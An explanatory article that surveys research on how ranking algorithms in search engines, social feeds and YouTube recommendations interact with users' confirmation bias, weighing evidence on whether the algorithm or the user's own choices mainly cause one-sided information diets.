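# How Algorithmic Bias and Human Bias Interact in Search, Recommendation and AI Assistants

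## How search and recommendation systems learn from their users

Search engines and recommender systems select a few items from a very large collection to show a person. A search engine selects them in response to a query, the words that someone types. A recommender system chooses posts, videos or products without a query, usually by predicting what the person will click, watch or like. Both rely on a ranking algorithm, which determines which items appear and in what order. Assistants, mostly chatbots, are newer and answer a request directly instead of giving the user a list of sources.

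Engineers build search and recommendation systems largely from records of past use, so what people asked and opened before helps determine what others see now. Those records also reflect the views people already held. Algorithmic bias, a systematic tilt in what a system shows, therefore occurs alongside confirmation bias, the human tendency to seek, notice and believe what fits a view one already holds.

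### One search

Suppose someone who suspects that coffee harms the heart types "caffeine health risks". The engine searches an index, a stored record of pages that its software visited earlier, rather than the live Web, and retrieves candidates that might answer the query. It can find them by matching the typed words, but newer models also match meanings and can retrieve a good page that lacks some of those words. The engine then scores each candidate for predicted relevance, sorts the candidates by score and displays the top of the list, usually ten links along with images, maps or related questions.

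The system logs what the person does next. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) gave an unusually detailed public account of one such log when it decided what remedies to impose on Google for monopolising search. Google's "super query log", named Glue, holds the query's text and language, the user's location and device type, the results Google displayed, and the user's clicks, hovers and time on the page. Google also records whether and how quickly users come back from a page, which may be a sign that the page disappointed them. Navboost, a part of Glue, is in effect a giant table of queries and the clicks that followed them. Google trains it on 13 months of data, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.

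The same opinion describes RankEmbed, a Google model that matches queries to pages by meaning and learns from human raters' scores for pages as well as from search logs. Google says in its public explanation of how search works that it turns aggregated and anonymised interaction data into signals of relevance, and that its systems are not designed to analyse a page's viewpoint. That may well be true, but the results can still favour a political or medical opinion that nobody programmed into the ranking. If most people who search for "caffeine health risks" are already worried, and worried people open the alarming headlines, then alarming pages collect the clicks. A ranking that learns from those clicks can favour alarming pages without containing any representation of how alarming they are.

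Chatbots take in less click and query data directly than search engines do. According to the court, Google does not use this data in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its Gemini models. It does use "Search data" to train a model that helps write the AI Overviews above its search results, but the plaintiffs never established what kind of data or how much. Any answer composed from search results still depends on which pages ranked near the top.

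### One feed refresh

A feed has no search query, so the system has to predict what the user wants from other data. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published the code for its "For You" feed and a description of how it works. When a user opens the feed, the system fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers recent posts from those accounts and posts from the rest of the network. To find the latter, it converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. It measures the match with the dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

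The surviving posts go to a neural network adapted from Grok, a language model from the company xAI. For each post it estimates the probability of fifteen different actions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to read, a block and a report. A weighted sum turns these into one number:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

Welcome actions, such as likes and replies, carry positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The choice of weights can change which posts rank highest. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a report −50. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A quarrelsome post with chances of 6%, 6% and 0.2% scores 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.26, so it ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it and twice as likely to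 report it. If replies had a weight of 1 instead, the pleasant post would rank higher.

After scoring, the system lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise fill the feed, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, keeps the highest-scoring posts and finally checks for spam, violence and deleted posts. X reports that it has removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb from the system. The model predicts relevance from sequences of engagement, so each time the feed refreshes, the user's past behaviour affects both which candidates are found and how they are scored.

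Other platforms work in much the same way. Meta's public document *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a system that gathers public content and predicts the user's interest partly from what the user recently followed or liked. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* explains that on the video tab, a lightweight model first narrows the available videos to roughly 1,000, and other models then make their predictions. A video removed at the first stage is never shown, so the user cannot show interest in it.

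Researchers use "exposure" for what a system shows a user and "engagement" for what the user does with it (clicks, viewing time, likes, shares, follows). With personalisation, exposure depends on the user, so two people who refresh at the same moment get different feeds. A system can also learn from its users without personalising. A search engine that pools everyone's clicks can show a newcomer results that reflect a crowd's leaning the newcomer does not share, while a personalised feed shows each user something closer to their own leaning.

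Search and recommendation systems form a feedback loop with their users, in which a system's output shapes behaviour that then shapes its next output. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of the research, divides this loop into prediction, interaction and retraining, each of which influences the others.

### Why the log is a poor sample

Click logs are an unreliable record of users' judgement because users don't look at every item or always click on the one they judge best. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) defines position bias as the tendency to interact with items higher in a list even when those items may not be very relevant. This happens partly because users trust the ranking and partly because they stop reading before the end of the list.

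Suppose two equally good pages rank first and fifth in a list of search results. Of every 100 searchers, 80 look at the first page and 20 look at the fifth, and half of those who look at a page click on it. The first page therefore gets 40 clicks and the fifth gets 10. An engineer who relied on the raw counts would conclude that the first page was four times as good and keep it on top. Engineers usually correct for this by dividing each count by the share of searchers who looked at the page. Both 40 ÷ 0.8 and 10 ÷ 0.2 equal 50, the number of clicks each page would get if all 100 searchers looked at it. But engineers have to estimate that share, commonly by shuffling some results and measuring how the clicks change.

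Items that were never shown raise a harder problem, because they have no clicks to adjust. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, calls this exposure bias. A missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it, and the log looks the same in both cases. Explicit ratings suffer from selection bias, because people choose what to rate. The survey cites researchers who asked users to rate randomly picked songs or other items, then compared these ratings with the ones users had given to items they chose themselves. The comparison indicated that ratings are not missing at random in ordinary data.

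### Biased compared with what?

A system is biased relative to some baseline, and people who argue about algorithmic bias often have different baselines in mind. Suppose an index holds 100 pages on caffeine and health, of which 70 warn of harm and 30 reassure. A page of ten results with seven warnings matches the index, so it is unbiased by that baseline. Measured against an even split, the same page favours warnings. Neither baseline is the correct one, because the index may itself be lopsided if people who worry about caffeine write more about it, and an even split would be a poor standard if the evidence pointed one way.

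Whether the results for "caffeine health risks" are biased depends on which pages they are compared with. The engine's selection is skewed relative to all pages on caffeine and health, but if the comparison includes only pages that match the query, the engine has done what the user asked and the skew came from the user.

The common baseline for feeds is chronological order, which shows the newest posts first from the accounts the user follows. It does not depend on predicted engagement, but it is not neutral, because the user picked the accounts. If someone follows politicians from only one party, their chronological feed will be one-sided, and a ranking algorithm that reorders the same posts cannot make the party balance worse. Measured against this baseline, the algorithm has no partisan bias, even though the user sees only one party.

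### Confirmation bias in asking, opening and judging

Confirmation bias can act at three moments in a search, and it leaves different traces at each. One is the wording of the query. For example, "caffeine health risks" is narrower than "caffeine health effects" because it presumes that caffeine is harmful. The wording restricts the candidate results before the engine ranks them.

Users' existing beliefs can affect which results they open. A coffee drinker who worries that coffee is harmful may click on a headline about heart rhythm and skip one about longevity. The system logs that click in the same way as a click based on quality. Position bias, the tendency to click on results near the top, makes the log even harder to interpret. If the headline that matched the user's worry was also listed first, the click alone can't show whether its content or its position attracted the user.

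The bias can also affect how people judge what they read. Someone may open both articles, accept the alarming one at once and look for flaws in the other. The log may then show two clicks and two long visits, with no sign of a preference, even though the reader comes away more convinced than before. Balancing the results would have changed what the reader was shown and perhaps what they clicked, but it might have done little to change their belief. A study that counts clicks and a study that measures opinions can therefore produce different findings about the same system without either being wrong.

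### The cycle of bias on the Web

The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates describes these distortions as a cycle that runs from the Web to the algorithm, then to the screen, and through the user back to the Web. It begins before any ranking with activity bias, because a few people write most of the content. In a set of Amazon reviews from 2013 that Baeza-Yates analysed with Diego Saez-Trumper, 4% of the active users had written half of the reviews. The writers' languages, locations and opinions introduce data bias, and sampling bias arises because a system collects only part of this content. The algorithm may then add bias that was not in its input. (Baeza-Yates uses the term algorithmic bias only for this addition, which is a narrower definition than bias against a stated baseline.) On the screen, layout and order influence what users look at, and confirmation bias enters when users choose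 from what they see.

In the last step of the cycle, search results shape new web content. Baeza-Yates gives the example of a blogger who searches for a topic, quotes a few sources from the results and publishes a new post. The search engine can then find this post, which repeats what it had already ranked highly. Baeza-Yates calls this second-order bias. In a 2008 study, he and his colleagues found that about 35% of the content on the Chilean Web was duplicated, and they could trace some pages back to the pages they were derived from.

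This feedback also distorts measurements of bias. If enough writers draw on the top results, the whole collection of documents gradually comes to resemble those results. An auditor who compares the top results with the collection will then find less and less bias, even though readers have fewer views to choose from.

### Dividing the responsibility

Bias can enter at so many points that it is hard to tell who or what made a person's reading one-sided. In a hypothetical experiment, a neutral person on a balanced system spends 50% of their reading time on pages that warn against caffeine. The same person would spend 60% on a system biased towards those pages, and a worried person would spend 65% on the balanced system. If the effects of the system's bias and the person's worry simply add, the worried person on the biased system should spend 75%. If the figure is 90% instead, the extra 15 points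 come from the interaction between the two. If it is 65%, the system's bias has made no difference to someone who would have found those pages anyway. A system biased towards reassurance might bring the worried person back to about 50%.

Researchers cannot get these four figures from ordinary logs. Worried people get feeds that their earlier worries helped to shape, so tilted users and tilted systems tend to occur together, and separating their effects takes an experiment or a model with strong assumptions. Researchers disagree about how much of the one-sidedness in a person's information is due to the system, how much to the person, and how much only to the combination. Some hold the ranking algorithm mainly responsible, as in the idea of the filter bubble, in which personalised selection shows people mostly what fits their existing views. Others point to what users choose for themselves,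 and a third group points to how each tilt reinforces the other.

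## The view that the ranking algorithm is the main cause

People who hold the algorithm mainly responsible accept that users have their own leanings. They argue that the algorithm determines what users can react to, and that users cannot correct for a selection they do not know about. The internet activist Eli Pariser made the best-known version of this argument in his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011).

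### Pariser's filter bubble

In Pariser's description of personalisation, a company works out who someone is and what they like, supplies content to match, and keeps adjusting the match. One of his objections was that this is invisible, so someone who searches for a topic sees no sign that a neighbour would have got different results. The searcher also did not choose the selection, whereas a person who buys a conservative newspaper knows roughly what slant to expect. Pariser used the term "invisible autopropaganda" because the selection is based on people's past behaviour, so they see their earlier interests reflected in what looks like a neutral picture of the world.

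The evidence in 2011 was thin. Pariser asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" and found that one friend's first page featured the revolution then under way while another's did not mention it. That year the journalist Jacob Weisberg asked five people with differing politics to search for "Obamacare" and the names of politicians. Their results differed only slightly, and the differences did not look ideological. Neither test was large enough to show how common such differences were. Both looked only at what people saw, so they could not test Pariser's further claim that a hidden selection changes what people think, which requires researchers to control the selection themselves.

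### Experiments with reordered search results

The first experiments of this kind measured attention. In the 2000s Thorsten Joachims, Bing Pan and colleagues changed the order of Google's results without telling the searchers, and recorded where they looked and clicked. People still favoured the top results, even when more relevant ones were lower down. Similarly, in an analysis of about 300 million logged clicks, the last result on the first page drew 140% more clicks than the first result on the second, although the engine had ranked them next to each other.

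The psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson then asked whether the order of search results could also change opinions. Their paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. Epstein (2023) included the full paper in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

Each of the first three experiments recruited 102 people in San Diego. They read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle before answering again. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, listed six to a screen, and only the order differed. One group saw the most pro-Gillard pages first, another saw the most pro-Abbott pages first, and a control group got an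 order that favoured neither. Epstein and Robertson picked a foreign election so that participants would have no settled view. Average familiarity with the candidates was indeed low, at 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Their main measure, "vote manipulation power", is the proportional growth in support for the candidate whom the ranking favoured:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people in the two slanted groups who backed the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number who did afterwards. In the first experiment the VMP was 48.4%, which means that the number of supporters rose by 48.4%, not that 48.4% of voters changed sides. If 50 people out of 100 had backed the favoured candidate before searching, about 74 would have afterwards.

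When Epstein and Robertson asked participants whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, 75% did not mention bias and were counted as unaware of the slant. In the second experiment, the researchers disguised the slant by moving one page that favoured the other candidate up to fourth place. The VMP was 63.3% and 85% were unaware, though the difference from 75% could be due to chance. In the third experiment, they put the opposing page in third place. Ratings of the candidates again moved as predicted, but the groups' voting choices no longer differed significantly.

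The last two experiments were larger and less artificial. One drew more than 2,000 people from all 50 US states, and the other recruited voters in India shortly before the final votes of the 2014 general election. From all the experiments, Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

They concluded from this that a search company could decide close elections. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 voters are online and 80 of those are undecided, split evenly between two candidates. A VMP of 25% turns 40–40 into 50–30, a lead of 20 votes, which is enough to decide any election closer than 2%. A rival campaign can answer a hostile newspaper with its own advertisements, but it has no comparable answer to the dominant search engine. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every undecided voter sees a slanted page, that nothing else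 reaches them and that the shift lasts until they vote. The experiments measured opinion only once, minutes after the search.

### Replications since 2024

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) is the closest recent replication and comes from the same research group. The study used Kadoodle with 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. The questions were whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking (breaking rock with pressurised fluid to extract oil and gas) is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The table combines the two slanted groups for each topic, and its percentage-point column is calculated from the counts in the paper.

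| Topic | People in slanted groups | Chose favoured view before | Chose favoured view after | Proportional increase | Increase in percentage points | Noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 | 38.2% |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 | 50.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 | 28.6% |

These are substantial effects for a single search. They are also smaller than the San Diego ones, and far more people noticed the slant. Noticing may not help much: in the large US experiment of 2015, the 8.6% who recognised the bias shifted further than the rest. (They may simply have been the people who read the most slanted pages.)

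This replication is less current than its publication date suggests, because Epstein and Li collected their data in March 2016, when result pages did not yet open with an AI-written summary. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025), from the same research programme, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces larger and larger shifts. If so, a single session understates the influence of a search engine that favours one side for months.

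Other researchers have found related effects, mostly in health. Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, cite an experiment in which results biased towards incorrect information about medical treatments led people to make incorrect decisions. Epstein and Li say that others have "partially or fully replicated" the manipulation effect many times, but their list of replications includes an experiment which found that ranking did not affect how much people's attitudes changed.

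### An experiment in which order seemed not to matter

That experiment is the main evidence against a general ranking effect. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 364 people with mild views on one of five topics, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Each participant saw one page of ten results, five on each side, and had to spend at least two minutes on it. The researchers ordered the results to give little, moderate or extreme bias. In the extreme version, all five results for one side appeared above all five for the other.

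Searching changed opinions, with 70% of participants moving by at least one point on a seven-point scale. But the average size of the change did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if the arrangement had no effect as if it had one.

The contents of the first page are part of the explanation. In San Diego, the first screen of the undisguised ranking showed six results favoring one candidate, and people spent most of their time there, so anyone who stopped early had read only one side. Draws and colleagues put both sides on a single page, and their participants read it more evenly than searchers usually do. About 55% clicked the first result and 15% the sixth, with little decline after that, whereas in earlier studies clicks had fallen to roughly 3% by the tenth.

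Draws and colleagues compared the absolute size of attitude change, which ignores its direction. Suppose ten people see a balanced page, and five move up one point while five move down one point. The average size of the change is 1. If a slanted page makes eight move up one point and two move down one point, the average size is still 1, even though the slant has shifted opinion upward overall. A null result on this measure therefore cannot rule out the shift towards the favoured side that Epstein and Robertson reported.

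Draws and colleagues also checked whether people moved towards the side their page favoured, in an analysis they had not registered in advance. With extreme bias, people whose page favoured the supporting side moved 0.50 points towards support, and people whose page favoured the opposing side moved 0.17 points away from support. Taken alone, this gap was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but it was one of several exploratory comparisons. Averaged over the two directions, movement towards the favoured side was about 0.01 points with little bias, 0.09 with moderate bias and 0.34 with extreme bias. The algorithm-first view predicts this pattern, though the effect was modest.

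The same data suggest that ranking changes people's minds by affecting which pages they read, rather than through position itself. Under extreme bias, supporting pages made up 74% of clicks when they came first and 32% when they came last, and people tended to move towards whichever side they had read more of. Among the 77 participants who read equally from both sides, the direction of the ranking made no difference. If so, anything that makes people read further down will weaken the effect of ranking.

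### Feeds that rank by engagement

In search experiments, researchers deliberately slant the results and measure the effect. For feeds, the view that the algorithm is the main cause also needs evidence that ordinary ranking produces a slant without anyone intending it. Smitha Milli and colleagues looked for such evidence on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they showed 806 users the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them, along with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. They had registered their analysis in advance, so they could not choose a favorable comparison after seeing the results.

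The posts chosen for engagement made users feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and 0.08 standard deviations better about their own side. Both are small effects on feelings about particular posts, and the study did not test whether they last. But each user served as their own comparison, so differences between kinds of users cannot explain the effects.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published in August 2026, Ziv Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined whether X's feed reflects what its users care about. (This Epstein is not the author of the search experiments.) The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a standard psychological survey of 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that recorded both their algorithmic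 "For You" feed and the feed of accounts they followed. The researchers then scored the posts for the same values.

Posts from followed accounts matched users' stated values fairly well, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values than posts that fitted them. In an article republished by the news site Stuff, the researchers say the algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

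The researchers trace this misalignment to the heavy weight the system gives replies. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to the paper's figures as reported in Gault's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Yet the feed followed the values in the posts people replied to more closely than the values in the posts they liked. A summary in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes too far when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because the researchers report that pattern for replies, not for likes and reposts.

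The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats' stronger tendency to reply to posts they object to, though Epstein told Gault that finding the cause would take more research. The study was observational, so this explanation is an inference from patterns in the feeds. The study describes the feed in late 2024. Nikita Bier, formerly head of product at X, has said X has since cut such recommendations by an order of magnitude, according to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report that gives no data for the claim.

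Changing the ranking rule can give people quite different feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers let people set how much weight their feed should give to each value, in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. The resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones.

These findings support the claim that ranking adds a bias of its own, but they contradict Pariser about its direction. The feed in the 2026 study showed people more of what they objected to, whereas a filter bubble would have shown them little that could provoke an angry reply. Engagement ranking can therefore distort what people see without limiting them to opinions they already hold.

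### Whose views a ranking can move

The search experiments that found large shifts used participants whose opinions were easy to shift. These participants had no strong opinion, and in San Diego they knew almost nothing about the candidates and had no stake in the result. Familiarity may also explain some of the variation between topics. Epstein and Li's participants rated their familiarity with the arguments at about 3 out of 10 for artificial intelligence, about 4 for fracking and 7.3 for sexual orientation, and their opinions shifted least on sexual orientation. Three topics are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern fits the idea that ranking has the most influence when people know little about a topic.

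Fewer studies have looked at people who already hold opinions. Wang and Liu gave 1,321 such people three searches in a row on topics such as school uniforms, with result pages that favoured one side to varying degrees. Most of the attitude change came in the first search. The timing of the biased page within the session affected the direction of change mainly among people who described themselves as less open to conflicting views, so the same biased results affected different readers differently.

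This is a problem for Pariser's argument, because personalisation works best on people with a long record of consistent choices. The effects in the reordering experiments appeared in people without firm views, who would have left little on that topic for a system to learn from. A strong filter bubble needs users whose preferences are clear enough to detect but still open to change, and no experiment described here tested personalised rankings on such people.

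The reordering experiments show that a one-sided first page of search results can change a weakly held view. Because the experimenters supplied the slant and chose the participants, the experiments can't establish how often this happens in ordinary use, or that most people get one-sided information this way. Epstein and Li themselves estimate that about 86% of searches seek simple facts. Many of the rest are by people who have already made up their minds, and many return pages from both sides. Robertson, who helped discover the manipulation effect, found with other colleagues in 2023 that Google users chose more partisan news than the search engine showed them. Researchers tested feed ranking more directly in 2023 by changing it on X for seven weeks and measuring whether opinions changed.

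## The view that users' own choices are the main cause

People who hold users mainly responsible can accept everything the search experiments found. They claim that in ordinary life most people never watch anything extreme, and the few who watch a lot of it went looking for it. If they are right, committed partisans would read much the same things even if rankings were perfectly even-handed. The evidence for this view comes mainly from records of what people saw and did on their own computers.

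### What Google showed people and what they read

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) supplied the fullest evidence for this view in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. They recruited American volunteers around the 2018 and 2020 elections and gave them a browser extension that saved the first page of results from each Google search. *Nature* published the study in 2023. Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*, reports that the published sample included 275 people and 102,114 pages of results in 2018, and 418 people and 226,035 pages in 2020. The preprint, the source of the detailed figures here, lists 459 people in 2020.

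The researchers compared the links on those pages (exposure) with two kinds of engagement. "Follows" were visits to a site within a minute of seeing the results, while "overall engagement" covered every address in the person's browser history, however they got there.

Each news site's partisanship score is based on who shared it among a panel of Twitter accounts previously matched to American voter rolls. A site that only Democrats shared scores −1, and one that only Republicans shared scores +1. The New York Times scores −0.26, The Wall Street Journal 0.01, Fox News 0.61 and Breitbart 0.74. A score of zero means that both parties shared the site equally, not that the site is neutral.

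The score for a page of results is the mean of the running averages of its news sites' scores, taken from the top down, so sites near the top count for more. If the sites score 0.6, 0 and −0.3 in that order, the running averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the page scores 0.33. With the same sites in reverse order, the page scores −0.12.

The researchers classed a site as unreliable if it appeared on an earlier academic list of fake-news sites or scored below 60 out of 100 with NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. In the table, the partisan gap is the average score for strong Republicans minus the average for strong Democrats.

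| | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 | Unreliable share of news, 2018 | Unreliable share of news, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| Opened from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 | 2.36% | 2.03% |
| Visited anywhere | 0.206 | 0.134 | 3.03% | 1.86% |

In both years, the two parties' search results differed less than a third as much as their overall reading did. Even the average difference in reading was moderate, since 0.134 is the distance between Fox News and Breitbart.

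The pattern was stronger on the right. Robertson and colleagues compared each group with independents, allowing for age, education, query wording and other factors. Strong Republicans opened search results that were 0.09 points further right in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020, though the 2020 difference was only weakly significant. Strong Democrats' choices of search results did not differ detectably from those of independents. Both groups differed from independents in their overall browsing, a comparison that does not account for query wording. Strong Democrats read news 0.10 points further left in 2018 and 0.03 in 2020, and strong Republicans read news 0.10 and 0.08 points further right. Strong Republicans also visited more unreliable news than independents in both years, but there was no consistent sign that Google had shown them more of it.

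In Scientific American's *People, Not Google's Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan 'Bubbles' Online*, Robertson explains that "Google doesn't do that much personalization in general." The one exception was that people aged 65 and over saw more right-leaning results than the youngest adults, for reasons the study does not establish. In 2018, the difference was 0.115 points after all adjustments, almost twice the gap between strong partisans.

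### An earlier result from Facebook

Researchers at Facebook had reached a similar conclusion about its feed. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015) followed serious news through three stages: what a user's friends shared, what appeared in the user's feed, and what the user clicked. The researchers scored each of about 226,000 articles by the stated politics of the people who shared it.

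Friends first reduced the share of opposing news that users could see. If liberals had received news from random users, about 45% of it would have been opposing, but only 23% of what their friends shared was. For conservatives, the figures were 40% and 34%. Among the articles friends had shared, ranking then made liberals 8% less likely to see an opposing one than an agreeing one, and conservatives 5% less likely. Among the articles they saw, liberals were 6% less likely to click on an opposing one than an agreeing one, and conservatives 17% less likely.

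Bakshy and colleagues concluded that friendships and clicks mattered more than ranking. That holds for conservatives, but for liberals ranking cut opposing news slightly more than clicking did. The sample was also unusual because it included only people who stated their politics on their profiles. A follow-up by the same team, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), reports that they made up a quarter of active American adult users and used Facebook more than others did. Users with weaker political affiliations encountered more opposing news at every stage.

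### How people reach extreme videos

YouTube is a harder test of this view, because critics had accused its recommender system of leading viewers into "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme videos. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, including the recommendations beside each video. They used lists from researchers and watchdog groups to identify extremist channels, such as white-supremacist ones, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The "alternative" category is broad, and Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for over a fifth of the time participants spent watching channels in it.

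Only 15% of participants watched any alternative video, and 6% watched any extremist one. Just 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. Participants who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of alternative views and 85% of extremist views. About half of the views of each type came directly from a page outside YouTube, compared with 42% for mainstream news.

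Attitudes people had reported two years earlier also predicted what they watched. Chen and colleagues estimated that an otherwise typical person with the lowest score for hostile sexism in 2018 would watch 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week in 2020, and one with the highest score would watch 383 minutes.

Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes by adding one condition at a time. Viewers followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video in 0.17% of all video visits. In 0.07%, the recommendation also led to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching. Excluding people who subscribed to the recommended channel left 0.02%, and excluding those who subscribed to any channel of that type left 0.01%, from 3% of participants. The last two conditions remove most of the remaining cases, but they are justified only if viewers chose to subscribe on their own.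 The researchers call their figures a lower bound, and 3% of YouTube's whole audience over a few months would also be a very large number of people.

### Bots that stop imitating a person

Browsing records cannot show what people would have watched if they had left the choice to the recommender. To find out, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, replayed the real viewing histories of 125 people from a large panel of Americans. Of these people, 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched far-right news to varying degrees.

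For each history, four bots with their own accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then followed the real person's path for another 60 videos. The second always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. The researchers defined the person's preference as a difference:

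preference = partisanship of the person's path − partisanship of the recommended path

A positive difference means the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The difference was positive for all three rules, small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 increased it by 0.002 to 0.003 points, so thirty would add 0.06 to 0.09, roughly one standard deviation of the scores across videos. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

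Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had bots with a far-right viewing history switch to watching moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

This design comes closer to isolating the recommender's effect than browsing records do, but the real viewer also had a sidebar and a homepage, and may have picked the most partisan videos from them. The subtraction counts all such picks as preference, although the recommender helped to make them possible. The experiment therefore shows only that accepting recommendations blindly leads to more moderate videos than a partisan's own mixture of searching, subscribing and picking from recommendations.

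Other research supports this view less clearly. The 2023 study *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used automated accounts that followed trails of recommendations. Along the trail, the average slant moved only from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts. The recommendations barely became more extreme, but they were strongly one-sided from the start. An earlier review by Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender. YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline material, which may explain part of the disagreement, but outsiders cannot rerun the old system to check.

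The newest audit is evidence against the user-choice view. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, 2026) used bots with no viewing history to collect recommendations from YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. The recommendations favoured YouTube's own creators and politically engaged content over established journalism, and gave far-left and far-right figures disproportionate visibility. The bots had no preferences that could explain this pattern, though the recommender may still have been recommending what other viewers liked.

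### Objections and replies

One objection is that exposure on a search engine already reflects the user, since people's views affect how they word a query. Regressions by Robertson and colleagues support this. When they added query wording to a model that contained party, age and other traits, the share of variation in exposure that the model explained rose from 15% to 34% in 2018 and from 8% to 19% in 2020. This partly helps their case, because some of the small gap in exposure then comes from users too. But it also means that exposure doesn't measure the algorithm's effect alone. An engine might return very different sources for slightly different wordings, and an analysis that holds wording constant would miss that.

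The study scored whole sites, so it would record no difference if Google showed Democrats and Republicans different articles from the same newspaper. The scores also cover only about 22% of the sites that the researchers classed as news. However, the researchers used the same scores for what people opened, so coarse scoring should blur the gap in engagement as well as the gap in exposure. Bakshy and colleagues scored individual articles and still found that ranking had only a small effect, though on a different platform.

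The most serious difficulty is that people's choices may result from earlier recommendations. Someone who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2017 because YouTube suggested it would appear in Chen and colleagues' data as seeking out extremism. A subscription or followed account also keeps supplying content long after the suggestion that led to it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and make no causal claim. The 2018 attitude survey does not solve the problem, because people could have been watching such videos for years before they answered it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a later experimental paper, also notes that the subscription data cannot rule out that recommendations first exposed viewers to these channels.

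Defenders of the user-choice view can point out that many views began outside YouTube, and that the sidebar adapted quickly when the bots changed their viewing. Neither point is conclusive. Viewers may have found a link on another site because of that site's ranking, and a person can keep a preference even if the recommender stops acting on it within 30 videos.

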